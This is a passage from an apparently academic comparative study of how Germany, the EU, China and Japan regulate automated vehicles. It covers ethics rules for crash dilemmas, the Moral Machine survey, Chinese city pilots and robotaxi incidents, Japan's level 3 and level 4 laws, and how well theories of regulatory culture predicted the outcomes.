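In September 2020, 14 experts appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The recommendations cover road safety, privacy, fairness, the explanation of algorithmic decisions and responsibility, and only one is mainly about dilemmas. The experts doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They would accept the outcome as ethical if it resulted from how the car had been distributing risk throughout its driving, with the aim of making roads safer and road users more equal.

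This moves the moral question from a rare emergency to ordinary driving. Suppose a car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. In the middle of the gap, the passenger's risk of death is four per billion passes and the cyclist's is two. Moving away from the lorry lowers the passenger's risk to one but raises the cyclist's to four. Total deaths fall from six to five, so software that only minimised deaths would move over. The expert group would object, because it held that no category of road user should face more danger from automated cars than from human drivers. It also wanted cars to compensate for the vulnerability of people outside them. Slowing down would probably be better, since it lowers both risks and delays the car by only a few seconds.

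The last sentence of German rule 9 contains a version of the same idea, on people who have no part in creating the risk. Unlike the German rule, the European approach produces something an engineer can measure. An authority cannot observe how a car would choose between one death and three, because such crashes almost never happen, but it can measure how much room a fleet leaves cyclists over a million passes. However, the group did not set how much extra danger to passengers would be fair in exchange for a given gain in cyclists' safety, so any company that writes the software has to choose a figure.

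### The Moral Machine

Both groups reasoned from principle. Awad and colleagues (2018) instead asked the public in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between the outcome if it stayed on course and the outcome if it swerved. Each session had 13 such choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters with a given feature than characters without it.

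The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for humans over animals agrees with rule 7, but the preference for the young contradicts rule 9, which forbids any distinction by age. On the question the German commission could not settle, the public leaned clearly towards saving more people.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries, and the Southern consists largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern respondents also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets.

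These clusters are of little use for predicting regulation. Germany and the United States both belong to the Western cluster, yet in the year Germany published 20 ethical rules, American officials dropped ethics from the list of subjects on which they asked companies to report. Their citizens' instincts about runaway cars do not explain this difference.

There are also strong reasons not to turn survey answers into rules. Visitors to the site chose to take part and were mostly young, male and educated, so they do not represent their countries. The main objection, which a better sample would not remove, is that a majority's preference does not justify treating a minority as less worth saving. On average, respondents also spared people of higher status over those of lower status, which no government could write into law. The format pushed people towards such judgements because it offered no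 way to refuse the comparison. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let participants choose to treat people equally, most did.

Awad and colleagues argued that officials should know where the public disagrees so that they can explain their decisions, not that they should obey the results. This seems the right use of the data. A German minister who defends the ban on choosing by age now knows that many people will find the ban counterintuitive if a car kills a child.

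### What an ethics commission is good for

Germany's ethics commission caused no identifiable delay, although critics often suspect governments of using such commissions to postpone decisions. It finished in nine months, and parliament passed the level 3 amendment without waiting for it. The level 4 act came four years later, but in 2017 the cabinet had already adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules, according to the trade magazine Traffic Technology Today. The main obstacle in those years was the lack of technical standards.

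There is more evidence for the suspicion that the commission gave cover to industry. Two carmakers had seats, and the commission concluded that manufacturers face no special liability if they have done everything reasonable to make their systems safe. It compared a death caused by the software with one caused by a faulty airbag. But the members also agreed to move accountability from drivers to manufacturers and operators, and to limit what companies may do with data. The commission probably gave more cover to the government than to the industry. According to the law firm Hunton, Di Fabio said the guidelines "permit the use" of automated systems within limits such as human dignity. This endorsement from a former constitutional judge was very useful to a minister who wanted the cars on the road.

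It is unknown whether the commission's moral authority influenced the public. When the German government was asked in 2026 what it knew about acceptance of autonomous driving, it answered that its research had no results yet (Bundesregierung, *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland*, 2026).

The commission's clearest achievement is the wording of its rules. Legislators could adopt the priority of human life and the ban on considering personal characteristics because a mixed group had already agreed on short sentences. They omitted what was disputed, so the law, like the commission, does not settle how the number of victims should count. Some rules faded for reasons besides disagreement. The commission had made licensing conditional on automated vehicles causing less harm than human drivers. When members of parliament asked in 2026 which scientific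 benchmarks suit a comparison with human drivers, the federal government replied that a vehicle must prove its safety in every test case under internationally agreed criteria, and named no benchmark. The rules on dilemmas reached the statute, although the rule requiring less harm than human driving would affect far more lives.

### How German public reasoning fared

Jasanoff's account of civic epistemology fits the commission well. She describes a German public that trusts expert bodies when they bring together the parts of society with a stake in the matter and reach agreement in private. The commission closely matches this description, with members including a judge, a bishop and representatives of a motoring club, a consumer federation and carmakers, although pedestrians and cyclists were not represented. It reasoned from human dignity rather than from estimated deaths, and Germany passed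 a national statute before any regular service began.

Germany was the first country to pass a comprehensive national law that allows level 4 vehicles. This fits poorly with one part of Jasanoff's account, in which she expects Germany to forbid technologies that cross settled boundaries, as it forbade surrogacy. A defender could answer that the law made the driverless car acceptable by restoring the boundary, since the technical supervisor is a human in roughly the driver's old place. This is partly true, since the act avoids many dilemmas by requiring the car to stop, much as the embryo law headed off disputes over spare embryos. Still, if the theory can explain both a ban and a permit, it needs other evidence to support it.

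The statute also leaves more discretion than Jasanoff predicts. State authorities decide which streets are suitable, and manufacturers decide much of what happens in a crash. Kagan and Axelrad expect officials and industry to reach settlements. Carmakers had seats on the commission and parliament hardly altered the draft, which gives this view some support, though neither fact shows who wrote which clause.

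Economic interest could explain the law's early date as well as culture does. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages counts France as the other European pioneer of level 4 legislation, and France also has large carmakers to protect. The German government also meant the act as a temporary measure until European rules arrived, which they did a year later. But industrial interest does not explain why a traffic statute forbids software to weigh lives by personal characteristics. That clause imposes a duty manufacturers did not need, and it follows the constitutional reasoning that Jasanoff's work suggests looking for.

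## Local pilots under central direction in China

Chinese companies run thousands of robotaxis, but the national Road Traffic Safety Law is still written for human drivers. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, held its first reading of a chapter on automated vehicles only in August 2026. Germany, by contrast, passed a national law on driverless vehicles before any company ran a regular service there.

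City rules, ministry notices and trial permits have filled the gap. *Regulatory Divergence in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) describes a central hierarchy that combines national standards with local pilots, which is close to the method Heilmann found in older Chinese policy. Cities open some streets under provisional rules, and ministries draw on the results when writing national rules. Most recently, on 10 September 2026, nine central agencies called for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030.

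### City trials and ministry rules

The city of Beijing published China's first rules for testing automated cars on public roads in December 2017, and Shanghai issued its first test licences the following March. In April 2018 the ministries for industry, police and transport issued trial rules for the whole country. Cities still chose the roads and granted the permits, but the ministries set minimum conditions, such as a safety driver at the wheel. A 2021 revision let companies carry passengers and goods on a trial basis. Test cars have covered more than 220 million km, and cities have opened over 57,000 km of road to them, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

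Shenzhen went further in 2022 by setting rules for who is responsible when nobody is driving. It could do this because, as a special economic zone, it may depart from national law within its own territory. If the car has a driver, police hold the driver responsible for traffic offences, and the driver pays for a crash that was the car's fault. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager is responsible for both. An owner who has compensated a victim may recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. A pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi can therefore claim from the taxi company without first finding the error in its software.

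Beijing's regulation took effect in April 2025. It covers level 3 and above and sets out a sequence from road tests through demonstrations to regular use. It also supports automated private cars, whereas most earlier city trials involved taxis, buses and delivery vehicles.

The ministries kept control of the national market. To sell a model across China, a carmaker needs the industry ministry's approval, which no city can grant. In November 2023 four ministries started a trial through which level 3 and level 4 cars can get this approval. A carmaker applies together with a company that will operate the cars, and the host city has to support the application. The cars may drive themselves only in a named area. If one causes damage beyond the insurance limit, the operating company pays the victim and may then claim from whoever was at fault. In June 2024 the ministries picked nine groups of companies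 to take part.

### One taxi's route to paid service

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in Shanghai starts with tests on a closed track. Under the national rules of 2021, it must also insure each car for at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The car then goes onto approved public roads with temporary plates and a safety driver. Before it takes passengers, it must drive itself for at least 240 hours or 1,000 km in the planned area without a traffic offence or a crash for which it was responsible. California's much higher threshold of 50,000 miles in each testing phase applies to commercial deployment, while the Chinese figure covers only the first trips with passengers.

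The next licence allows a taxi service with a safety officer on board, and a further one allows fully commercial operation, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) explains. The city licensed 932 vehicles from 41 companies in 2025, but only 192 of the vehicles had permission for demonstration taxi services. Those cars completed about 556,000 orders that year, roughly as many as Waymo now completes in a week.

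Once the safety officer leaves the car, someone must watch it remotely. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require one remote officer per car, though the city may approve up to three cars per officer. That limit of three comes from the transport ministry's December 2023 guidance and also applies in Jiangmen, a smaller southern city. In Shanghai the company must also get staff to a stranded car within 15 minutes, and must stop operating and report after certain serious crashes. The measures add requirements on vehicle approval, registration and transport licensing for commercial service. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide.

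### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its level 2 system switched on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to the data Xiaomi published, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, the driver took over a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The impact came two to four seconds after the warning and killed three university students.

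In mid-April the industry ministry summoned about 60 representatives of the car industry. It told them to stop using terms like "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. Carmakers also had to get approval before sending software updates that changed the driving functions of cars already sold. In September the market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall more than 116,000 SU7s to improve their motorway assistance with a software update.

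A month before the crash, the industry ministry and the market regulator had already issued a notice on misleading claims and software updates. The deaths made the notice urgent and drew attention to the fact that Level 2 systems had become widespread but had no compulsory safety standard of their own. The ministry put them at 70.5 per cent of passenger cars in 2026, Xinhua reported. Officials published a draft standard in September 2025 and took final comments on it in April 2026. According to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), the draft covers systems from simple lane keeping to those that follow a navigation route. The government issued the standard in early July.

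The ministry still allowed some automation after the crash, and on 15 December 2025 it granted the first two level 3 permits under the 2023 notice. They allowed Changan's car to drive itself in traffic jams on certain expressways in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and a car from the Beijing carmaker BAIC to do so on certain expressways in the capital at up to 80 km/h. Both cars had to stay in one lane, and transport companies linked to the carmakers operated them, so private buyers could not use the function.

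### A hundred stopped taxis in Wuhan

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had its largest fleet in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of its cars there stopped in the road, some of them on the city's ring roads. They had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and their software defaulted to stopping on the spot as the safest response, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Other cars rear-ended some of them, and one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road until police arrived. Police reported no injuries.

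Wuhan suspended the service. At a meeting on 14 April, reported by CGTN (2026), the three ministries told every local authority to inspect its own testing programme and correct any problems it found. They also stopped new level 4 permits nationwide, so no company could add cars, begin a test project or enter another city. No public notice announced the permit freeze. Bloomberg reported it, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in a story The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The story also mentions an earlier freeze in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested over fears that taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

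*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that approvals resumed in July. Momenta soon received a test licence in Shenzhen. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in three outlying districts. The city's transport bureau had promised to publish the results of its investigation. According to the trade site FintecDaily, by early September Baidu had still not publicly explained the fault or said what it had changed.

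After the Cruise crash, California's regulators suspended Cruise, while Waymo kept expanding. China's ministries, by contrast, suspended Baidu's service in one city and also stopped all its competitors from expanding. The freeze was milder than a ban, since Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services, but companies could not predict it and had no published decision to challenge.

### Is China fast and permissive?

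China's reputation for allowing self-driving cars on the road first and regulating them later is fair for driver assistance before 2025 and for some cities' robotaxi permits, but not for the rest of its automated driving policy. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system in December 2021, four years before China issued its first level 3 permits, and German customers could buy it.

National legislation has been slower still. The Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004, and legislators amended single provisions in 2007, 2011 and 2021, as Xinhua notes. The police ministry proposed wording on automated driving in early 2021, but the amendment passed that April left it out. The August 2026 draft has 170 articles, nine of them on automated vehicles. Public comment closed on 26 September, and the draft was not yet law in late November.

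Under the draft, a car must pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before its manufacturer can get approval to produce it. Once registered, it may drive itself within its operational design domain. If it commits an offence while driving itself, the police deal with the manufacturer or importer, unless the company proves that the offence was unrelated to the automated function. If a privately owned level 3 car ran a red light in automated mode, the police would pursue the carmaker under the draft, whereas in Shenzhen they would pursue the person in the driver's seat.

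The draft article covers only traffic offences, although Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reported that carmakers would also be responsible for crashes. Compensation still follows the Civil Code and general traffic law. Guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court on 7 September confirms this and adds that judges may order companies to hand over driving data. The legal scholar Zheng Fei, who advised the government on the new chapter, told Sixth Tone (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, 2026) that liability during a handover between system and human remained unsettled. This is a serious omission because a level 3 driver could easily take control moments before an impact, as the Xiaomi driver did.

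The government has moved faster on technical standards. On 30 July 2026 it issued the first compulsory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests, and that a level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety file and then test parts of it. The version that officials completed in June also requires the car to cope on its own when its connection fails, something Baidu's cars had done badly. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links the standard to the Xiaomi crash, though that car had only driver assistance. Neither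 the crash nor the Wuhan outage can have prompted the whole standard. The consultation on the draft closed two weeks after the outage, so officials had begun work well before it.

China has therefore been quicker to deploy robotaxis than to pass statutes governing them. Officials grant trial permits quickly because they can withdraw them just as quickly. A company with a trial permit has much less security than a German carmaker with a type approval or an American one that needs no permit.

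### Maps and data

Every automated car records its surroundings, and Chinese law treats much of this as surveying, which requires a state licence. In August 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources stated that collecting coordinates, images or laser scans of a car's surroundings counts as surveying. A carmaker without a licence must hire a licensed Chinese company to collect and process the data. Foreign-owned companies cannot obtain the licence. Rules from 2021 also require companies to store important vehicle data in China and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

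These controls affect competition as well as security. Baidu holds a mapping licence, and in 2024 Tesla turned to Baidu for the maps its driver-assistance system needed in China. A foreign robotaxi company could not map Shanghai with its own cars, as Waymo does when it enters an American city. It would need a Chinese partner, which would have access to its most valuable data, and it could not freely use that data to train its software at home. A Chinese start-up faces a similar but smaller obstacle, since it too must buy or hire a licence.

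The controls are becoming stricter. Two compulsory standards on how cars collect and process location data, issued on 28 September 2026, take effect in October 2027. The industry ministry has also proposed a compulsory standard on vehicle data in general.

### Experiment first, consolidation later

The order of events supports Heilmann's prediction of local trials before national permission on some subjects and contradicts it on others.

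| Subject | First city rules | National rules |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests | Beijing, 2017 | Trial rules, 2018 and 2021 |
| Offences by a car with no driver | Shenzhen, 2022: owner or manager answers | Draft law, 2026: manufacturer or importer answers |
| Level 3 cars | Shenzhen, 2022, valid only in the city | Ministry trial, 2023; first permits, 2025 |
| Driver assistance | None of note | Compulsory standard, 2026 |
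| Mapping data | None of note | Ministry notice, 2022; compulsory standards, 2026 |

Road tests fit the prediction best, although the national rules came only four months after the first city rules, which left little time to learn from them. Cities also acted first on traffic offences, but the draft national law reverses Shenzhen's rule on whether the owner or the maker is responsible. The reversal may reflect a lesson from the trials. The developer often controls the cars in a robotaxi fleet, so the choice between owner and maker matters little there, but it is important for private cars. No published evaluation compares the two rules, so nobody outside the ministries can tell whether evidence or bargaining led to the change.

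The last two subjects count against the prediction. Cities did not try different mapping rules, because the central government regarded the data as a matter of national security. The experiment with driver assistance took place on customers, and a fatal crash helped end it. The safety standard for levels 3 and 4 also draws heavily on work outside China, since according to the ministry it covers the core of the UN technical regulation adopted five weeks earlier.

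American states also wrote rules for driverless cars before the federal government did, so the fact that local rules came first in China is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese habit. The central government's power over the trials is stronger evidence. It chose the companies for level 3, set a common limit on remote supervision and stopped new permits in every city at once. NHTSA has no such powers over California's permits.

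Consolidation of the rules covers vehicles more than services. Chongqing passed its own regulation in September 2026, with provisions for mountain roads, and Shanghai's new measures run until October 2031.

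## Law prepared by consultation in Japan

Japan passed national law before driverless services began, whereas Chinese cities opened their streets under provisional rules. The Diet, Japan's parliament, amended two statutes in 2019 to allow level 3 driving, and amended one of them again in 2022 to allow services without a driver. Ministries, police and manufacturers had worked out most of the content of these amendments beforehand. Kagan's comparison of Japan with the United States would lead one to expect this consultation, but also informal guidance rather than statutes.

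### Roadmaps and shared research

A chapter by Yamasaki, Fleischer and Schippl in *Acceptance and Diffusion of Connected and Automated Driving in Japan and Germany* (Eisenmann, Seibert and colleagues, 2025) describes how Japan prepared its law on automated driving. Until the 1990s, each ministry made policy with its own advisory councils and industry contacts. Later reforms moved much of this work to "policy conferences", committees under the prime minister or the Cabinet Office. One of them, the IT Strategy Headquarters, published a public–private roadmap for automated driving every year from 2014. A professor chaired the working group that drafted it. The group's members came from Toyota, the carmakers' association, a Hitachi parts company, the internet company DeNA, universities, the ministries and the police.

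Officials wrote each draft, and the minutes suggest that outside members mostly commented on it. Yamasaki and colleagues think that much of the bargaining happened earlier, in private soundings (*nemawashi*). Their view is partly inference, since private talks leave few records. The membership lists show that carmakers and technology companies had many seats, while transport operators and consumer organisations had few.

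The Cabinet Office also ran a research programme, SIP-adus ("adus" stands for "automated driving for universal services"). It began in 2014 and received between 2.4 and 3.5 billion yen a year, roughly $20–30 million. That was more than ten times the yearly budget of NHTSA's new data-gathering consortium. In 2019 its director came from Toyota, with deputies from Nissan and Honda among others, and the taxi federation sat on the steering committee. Carmakers used the programme for work they did not need to compete on, such as detailed road maps.

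The National Police Agency published guidelines in 2016 for tests on public roads with a driver on board. In its 2018 safety guidelines, the transport ministry said that an automated driving system should cause no injury accident that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable, a test that reappeared in UN Regulation 157. But Japanese traffic law required a driver, and guidelines could not override it. In 2018 a subgroup of the roadmap committee therefore drew up a charter of legal changes, after four meetings of about two hours each. The charter kept the existing rule on damages, under which the person who runs a car for their own benefit must normally compensate victims.

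### Level 3 and the Honda Legend

The transport ministry and the police agency shared the 2019 reform. The ministry is responsible for the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which governs how manufacturers build cars, and the agency for the Road Traffic Act, which governs how people use them. The law firm City-Yuwa's *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025) explains that both acts now define "automated driving equipment". This equipment consists of sensors, computers and software that take over all of a driver's perception, prediction, judgement and control, under conditions that the ministry sets for each system. It must record its own operation. At level 3 the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver. They may look at a phone while the system is on, but must take over when the car leaves its approved conditions.

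The Diet passed the traffic bill unchanged. On 11 April 2019 six members questioned ministers and officials in an upper house committee, which then rejected an opposition amendment. The full house passed the bill the next day, and the lower house passed it on 28 May. Neither house debated it in plenary session. The American SELF DRIVE bill also passed its first chamber easily, but its opponents in the Senate had the means to stop it.

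Both amendments took effect in April 2020, and SIP-adus dates the first level 3 type approval to that November. The car was a version of Honda's Legend saloon. According to IoT World Today's *Japan to Greenlight Self-Driving Vehicles in 2023* (2022), this was the first such approval of a passenger car anywhere. The system worked only in congested traffic on expressways. It could take over below about 30 km/h and had to hand back control above 50 km/h, which was below the UN limit of 60 km/h. It could not be used in heavy rain or thick fog. If the driver ignored its prompts, the car slowed to a stop with its hazard lights on.

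Honda began leasing the car in March 2021. It made only 100, priced at 11 million yen each, about 50% more than an ordinary Legend, and ended production of all Legends within about a year. The law was ready and the ministry had approved the car, but Honda never tried to sell it in volume.

### Permission for a service with no driver

The second reform took effect on 1 April 2023. The amended Road Traffic Act calls level 4 operation "specified automated operation" and does not count it as driving. According to The Legal 500's *Rulemaking developments for Level 4 autonomous driving*, the system must be able to stop the car safely by itself when its operating conditions are no longer met.

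An operator needs two approvals. The transport ministry approves the vehicle and its operating conditions. The prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the local police, approves the service. The operator sends the commission a plan that gives the vehicle type, the system's conditions of use, the route, the hours, the staff and the procedure after an accident. Before it decides, the commission must consult the transport ministry about the vehicle. It must also ask the mayors along the route whether the service would benefit local people, which a robotaxi company in Texas does not have to show.

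The operator must appoint a chief supervisor and install equipment that sends sound, pictures and the vehicle's position to a remote post, according to Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023). The operator must also protect the system against cyberattacks and send staff to the scene after a crash. An operator that breaks traffic law or handles an accident badly can lose its permit.

### Seven-seat carts in Eiheiji

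Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, was the first to use the new law. Its service runs for about 2 km along a former railway line that is now a path for cyclists and pedestrians. The plan was for one supervisor to watch three seven-seat electric carts. Their top speed is 12 km/h, according to IET's *Japan suspends its first driverless vehicle pilot programme*. A national research institute developed the system with Yamaha Motor, Mitsubishi Electric and Soliton Systems. The industry ministry (METI) and the transport ministry ran the project jointly.

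The transport ministry approved the vehicle on 30 March 2023, two days before the law took effect. The Fukui commission gave permission on 11 May, and METI announced that the service had started on 21 May. The legal process for the country's first driverless service took under two months, though the town had been running the carts at level 3 since 2021.

On 29 October a cart moving at about 4 km/h hit the pedal of a parked bicycle and made an emergency stop. None of its four passengers was hurt. The town suspended the service and, in a published report, attributed the collision to a failure to recognise the bicycle (The Japan Times, 2023). The carts resumed running in March 2024 after engineers improved the carts' visual recognition. By April, 1,348 people, mainly tourists, had used the service (Arab News), or about 50 a week while it was running.

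Unlike Cruise in California, the town stopped and disclosed what had happened without a regulator forcing it to. But the stakes were far smaller, and a town has less reason than a company to hide a minor accident. The accident also exposed a gap in the law. IATSS, a Japanese traffic safety research association, asked whether the rules are ambiguous about the remote supervisor's powers and duties.

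Responsibilities were also unclear in a more serious accident in April 2026, when an automated bus in the village of Yahiko, in Niigata prefecture, mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians after its operator had switched to manual driving. The village suspended the service and appointed a committee. According to The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026* (2026), the committee's draft report of 26 November contains criticism of the risk assessment, the training for manual intervention and the vague division of roles between village and contractor. The committee also described an organisation that put showing results ahead of safety. The bus had already caused two accidents. The automated system was not driving when the pedestrians were hurt, so the accident is better evidence of how public bodies run such trials than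 of how well the software works.

### New duties and a foreign taxi company

The government originally wanted level 4 services in at least 40 places by about fiscal 2025 and in more than 100 by 2030. Its newer target is 10,000 commercial automated vehicles by fiscal 2030, according to a Nikkei Asia story that ifeng relayed on 1 December 2026. The story also says that the transport ministry will bring a bill to the Diet session that opens in January. Developers of driving systems would share the duty to recall vehicles, which now falls on the carmaker. A carmaker that buys its software from another company may be unable to find or correct a fault quickly. The government also wants the Japan Transport Safety Board to investigate crashes involving automated vehicles. Germany's ethics commission had wanted an independent agency to do this.

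On 19 November the transport ministry published draft rules for vehicles without a driver's seat, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The rules create a category for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h unless the automated system is driving, and bring UN Regulation 185, with its safety management requirements, into Japanese law. Most of the provisions on driving systems take effect on 30 January 2027, only seven months after WP.29 adopted the regulation, which Japan had helped to draft. The public may comment until 19 December, and the ministry plans to issue the final rules six days later. That leaves little time for comments to change the rules, so anyone who influenced the text probably did so before the draft was published.

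Waymo has been testing in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025, with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu on board (News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*). Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO plan to start a driverless commercial service in 2027 and expand it to about 100 cars, but they still need official approval. Toyota will build the cars, electric bZ4Xs with Waymo's system, at a plant in Aichi prefecture, according to *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026).

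A foreign company is entering the market alongside a large taxi operator and the country's biggest carmaker, which may spare it the opposition that ride-sharing met. The taxi industry has kept ride-sharing in private cars out of most of Japan, but Yamasaki and colleagues note that some large taxi companies welcome automation because their drivers are ageing and hard to replace.

### Why Japan and Germany differ

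The chapter by Yamasaki, Fleischer and Schippl explains the approaches of Japan and Germany by their political institutions. In Japan the state sets a direction for the economy, as industry expects it to, and the Diet and the courts seldom obstruct the cabinet. German governments share power with coalition partners, the federal states and the European Union, and social movements have led them to negotiate with citizens over new technology. The countries also differ on transport. German law makes public authorities responsible for adequate local services, whereas Japan has long treated buses and railways as businesses that should cover their own costs. German officials therefore tend to see driverless shuttles as an addition to public transport, while in Japan the technology is primarily a matter of industrial policy.

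Public opinion may make the Japanese approach easier. For *Social Acceptance of Automated Driving in Germany and Japan*, Fleischer, Schippl and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country in May 2020. Among the Japanese, 52 per cent favoured a society with level 4 automated vehicles, against 36 per cent of the Germans. Forty-one per cent of the Germans strongly disagreed that the government should relax traffic safety rules for the technology, against 11 per cent of the Japanese. The sample covered only two regions in each country. Japanese respondents also chose the neutral answer more often, so the gap partly reflects reluctance to object.

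The chapter predicted that Japan might bring automated vehicles to market sooner than other countries if its cabinets stayed interested, and that Germany's wider negotiations would not necessarily be quick. The dates partly support these predictions.

| | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 law in force | April 2020 | June 2017 |
| First level 3 car approved | November 2020 | December 2021 |
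| Level 4 law in force | April 2023 | July 2021 |
| First level 4 service | May 2023 | No level 4 operating permit by April 2026 |

Germany passed its laws on level 3 and level 4 vehicles before Japan did, but Japan was the first to put its law to use at each level. Consultation is a plausible reason. Japanese officials wrote the rules while working with the companies that would apply for approval, whereas the technical standards needed for Germany's level 3 law came years after it passed. But Japan's first level 4 vehicle was a golf cart on a cycle path, and neither country has fleets comparable to those of Waymo or Pony.ai.

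### Consultation, demand and cost

Consultation does not appear to have slowed Japan down, either before the law changed or while operators waited for permits. The charter took four meetings, the Diet passed the law in weeks, and Eiheiji had its permit within six weeks of the law taking effect.

Cost and demand explain more. Honda's system was expensive and worked only in traffic jams. At Eiheiji, a town and two ministries supported a service with about 50 riders a week. Having one person supervise three carts saves at most two drivers, but the operator must still pay for monitoring equipment and staff who can reach a stranded cart. Rural bus routes already lose money, which is why private companies abandoned them.

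Consultation probably influenced where Japan started. The 2023 law was mainly meant for buses on fixed routes in sparsely populated areas, according to the US International Trade Administration. These areas had the worst driver shortages and the fewest incumbents who might object, but also the fewest passengers. Large vehicles came later. The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026) reports that earlier tests had used small vehicles or kept a driver on board. A robotaxi company would have started in Tokyo, but no Japanese company had a system ready for it. This lack of supply was a third constraint, which Waymo's arrival has begun to ease.

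### How the Japanese predictions fared

The most accurate prediction was that companies would negotiate with the ministry. They helped to write the roadmaps, the research programme and the charter, and took their disagreements to committees instead of courts. But in 2020 Taro Kono, then minister for regulatory reform, complained to the transport ministry and the police of "many meaningless regulations" on tests. The government's reform council is again discussing rules that hinder automated driving and AI, and aims to make recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

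Kagan's expectation that Japan would rely on informal guidance was less accurate. Japan had binding statutes for both levels while the United States was still issuing voluntary policies. Much of this difference comes from existing law, because Japanese statute required a driver and a ministry had to remove that requirement, while NHTSA faced no such statute. The prediction that decisions would be national is only half right, since the prefectures grant the permits, though under national criteria.

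Japan is also less unusual in cooperating with industry than the theory implies. German carmakers sat on the ethics commission, and European officials bargained with Tesla. Japan is more distinctive in how little anyone other than officials and industry contributed, including the Diet. The planned recall duty would be a step away from informality, because a statute would impose it on developers. The government also intends to add penalties to its AI law, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

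## How well culture explains the rules on automated driving

The theories of regulatory culture yielded 24 predictions about the five jurisdictions. Eleven were right, two were wrong, and 11 are unclear because the evidence is mixed or rival theories each explain part of it. Where theories disagreed and the evidence clearly supports one of them, the table counts the prediction as right. An asterisk marks a correct prediction where existing vehicle or traffic law would have led to the same outcome anyway.

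| | Timing | Form | Forum | Level of government | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unclear: federal recalls, but permits in more and more states | Unclear: federal guidance, detailed rules in California | Miss: agencies, not courts, stopped Cruise | Hit*: divided authority | Hit*: objective tests |
| European Union | Unclear: approval always comes first, but limits vary by product | Hit*: binding rules | Hit: bargaining with Tesla | Unclear: Union vehicle rules, national traffic law | Unclear: qualitative safety cases, which American officials also helped to write |
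| Germany | Hit*: permission before release | Hit*: national statute | Unclear: little evidence of who shaped the draft | Unclear: national law, but states approve operating areas | Hit: human dignity |
| China | Unclear: cities tested robotaxis first, but not driver assistance | Unclear: local rules came first on some subjects only | Hit: ministries decide | Hit: city trials under central control | Unclear: no published evaluation of the trials |
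| Japan | No prediction | Miss: statutes, not guidance | Hit: committees with industry | Unclear: national criteria, prefectural permits | Hit: expert judgement after consulting business |

Another scorer could mark several cells differently. For example, giving the $243 million verdict against Tesla more weight than the suspension of Cruise would change the American miss on forum to a hit. The forum hits for the European Union and Japan are also less distinctive than they look, because Cruise and NHTSA settled by agreement too.

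The asterisks matter more than the totals. For decades before driverless taxis existed, American law had divided authority over cars between Washington and the states and had required objective standards. Germany already approved vehicles before sale under EU rules, and it needed a statute to allow cars without drivers. The six hits without asterisks cover Tesla's bargaining with European officials, the constitutional reasoning in German law, the committees and expert judgement in Japan, and the power of Chinese ministries over companies and city trials. All six concern who decides, whom they consult and which reasons persuade them, rather than how strict the rules are.

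### Studies that look for culture in policy documents

Mladenović, Stead and colleagues (2020), in *Governance cultures and sociotechnical imaginaries of self-driving vehicle technology*, looked for signs of national culture in 28 official documents from 2013 to 2019. Eleven came from Finland, 11 from Britain and six from Germany, countries with different administrative traditions. They asked what each government expected self-driving cars to do for society, which risks it proposed to govern and how, and whom it made responsible.

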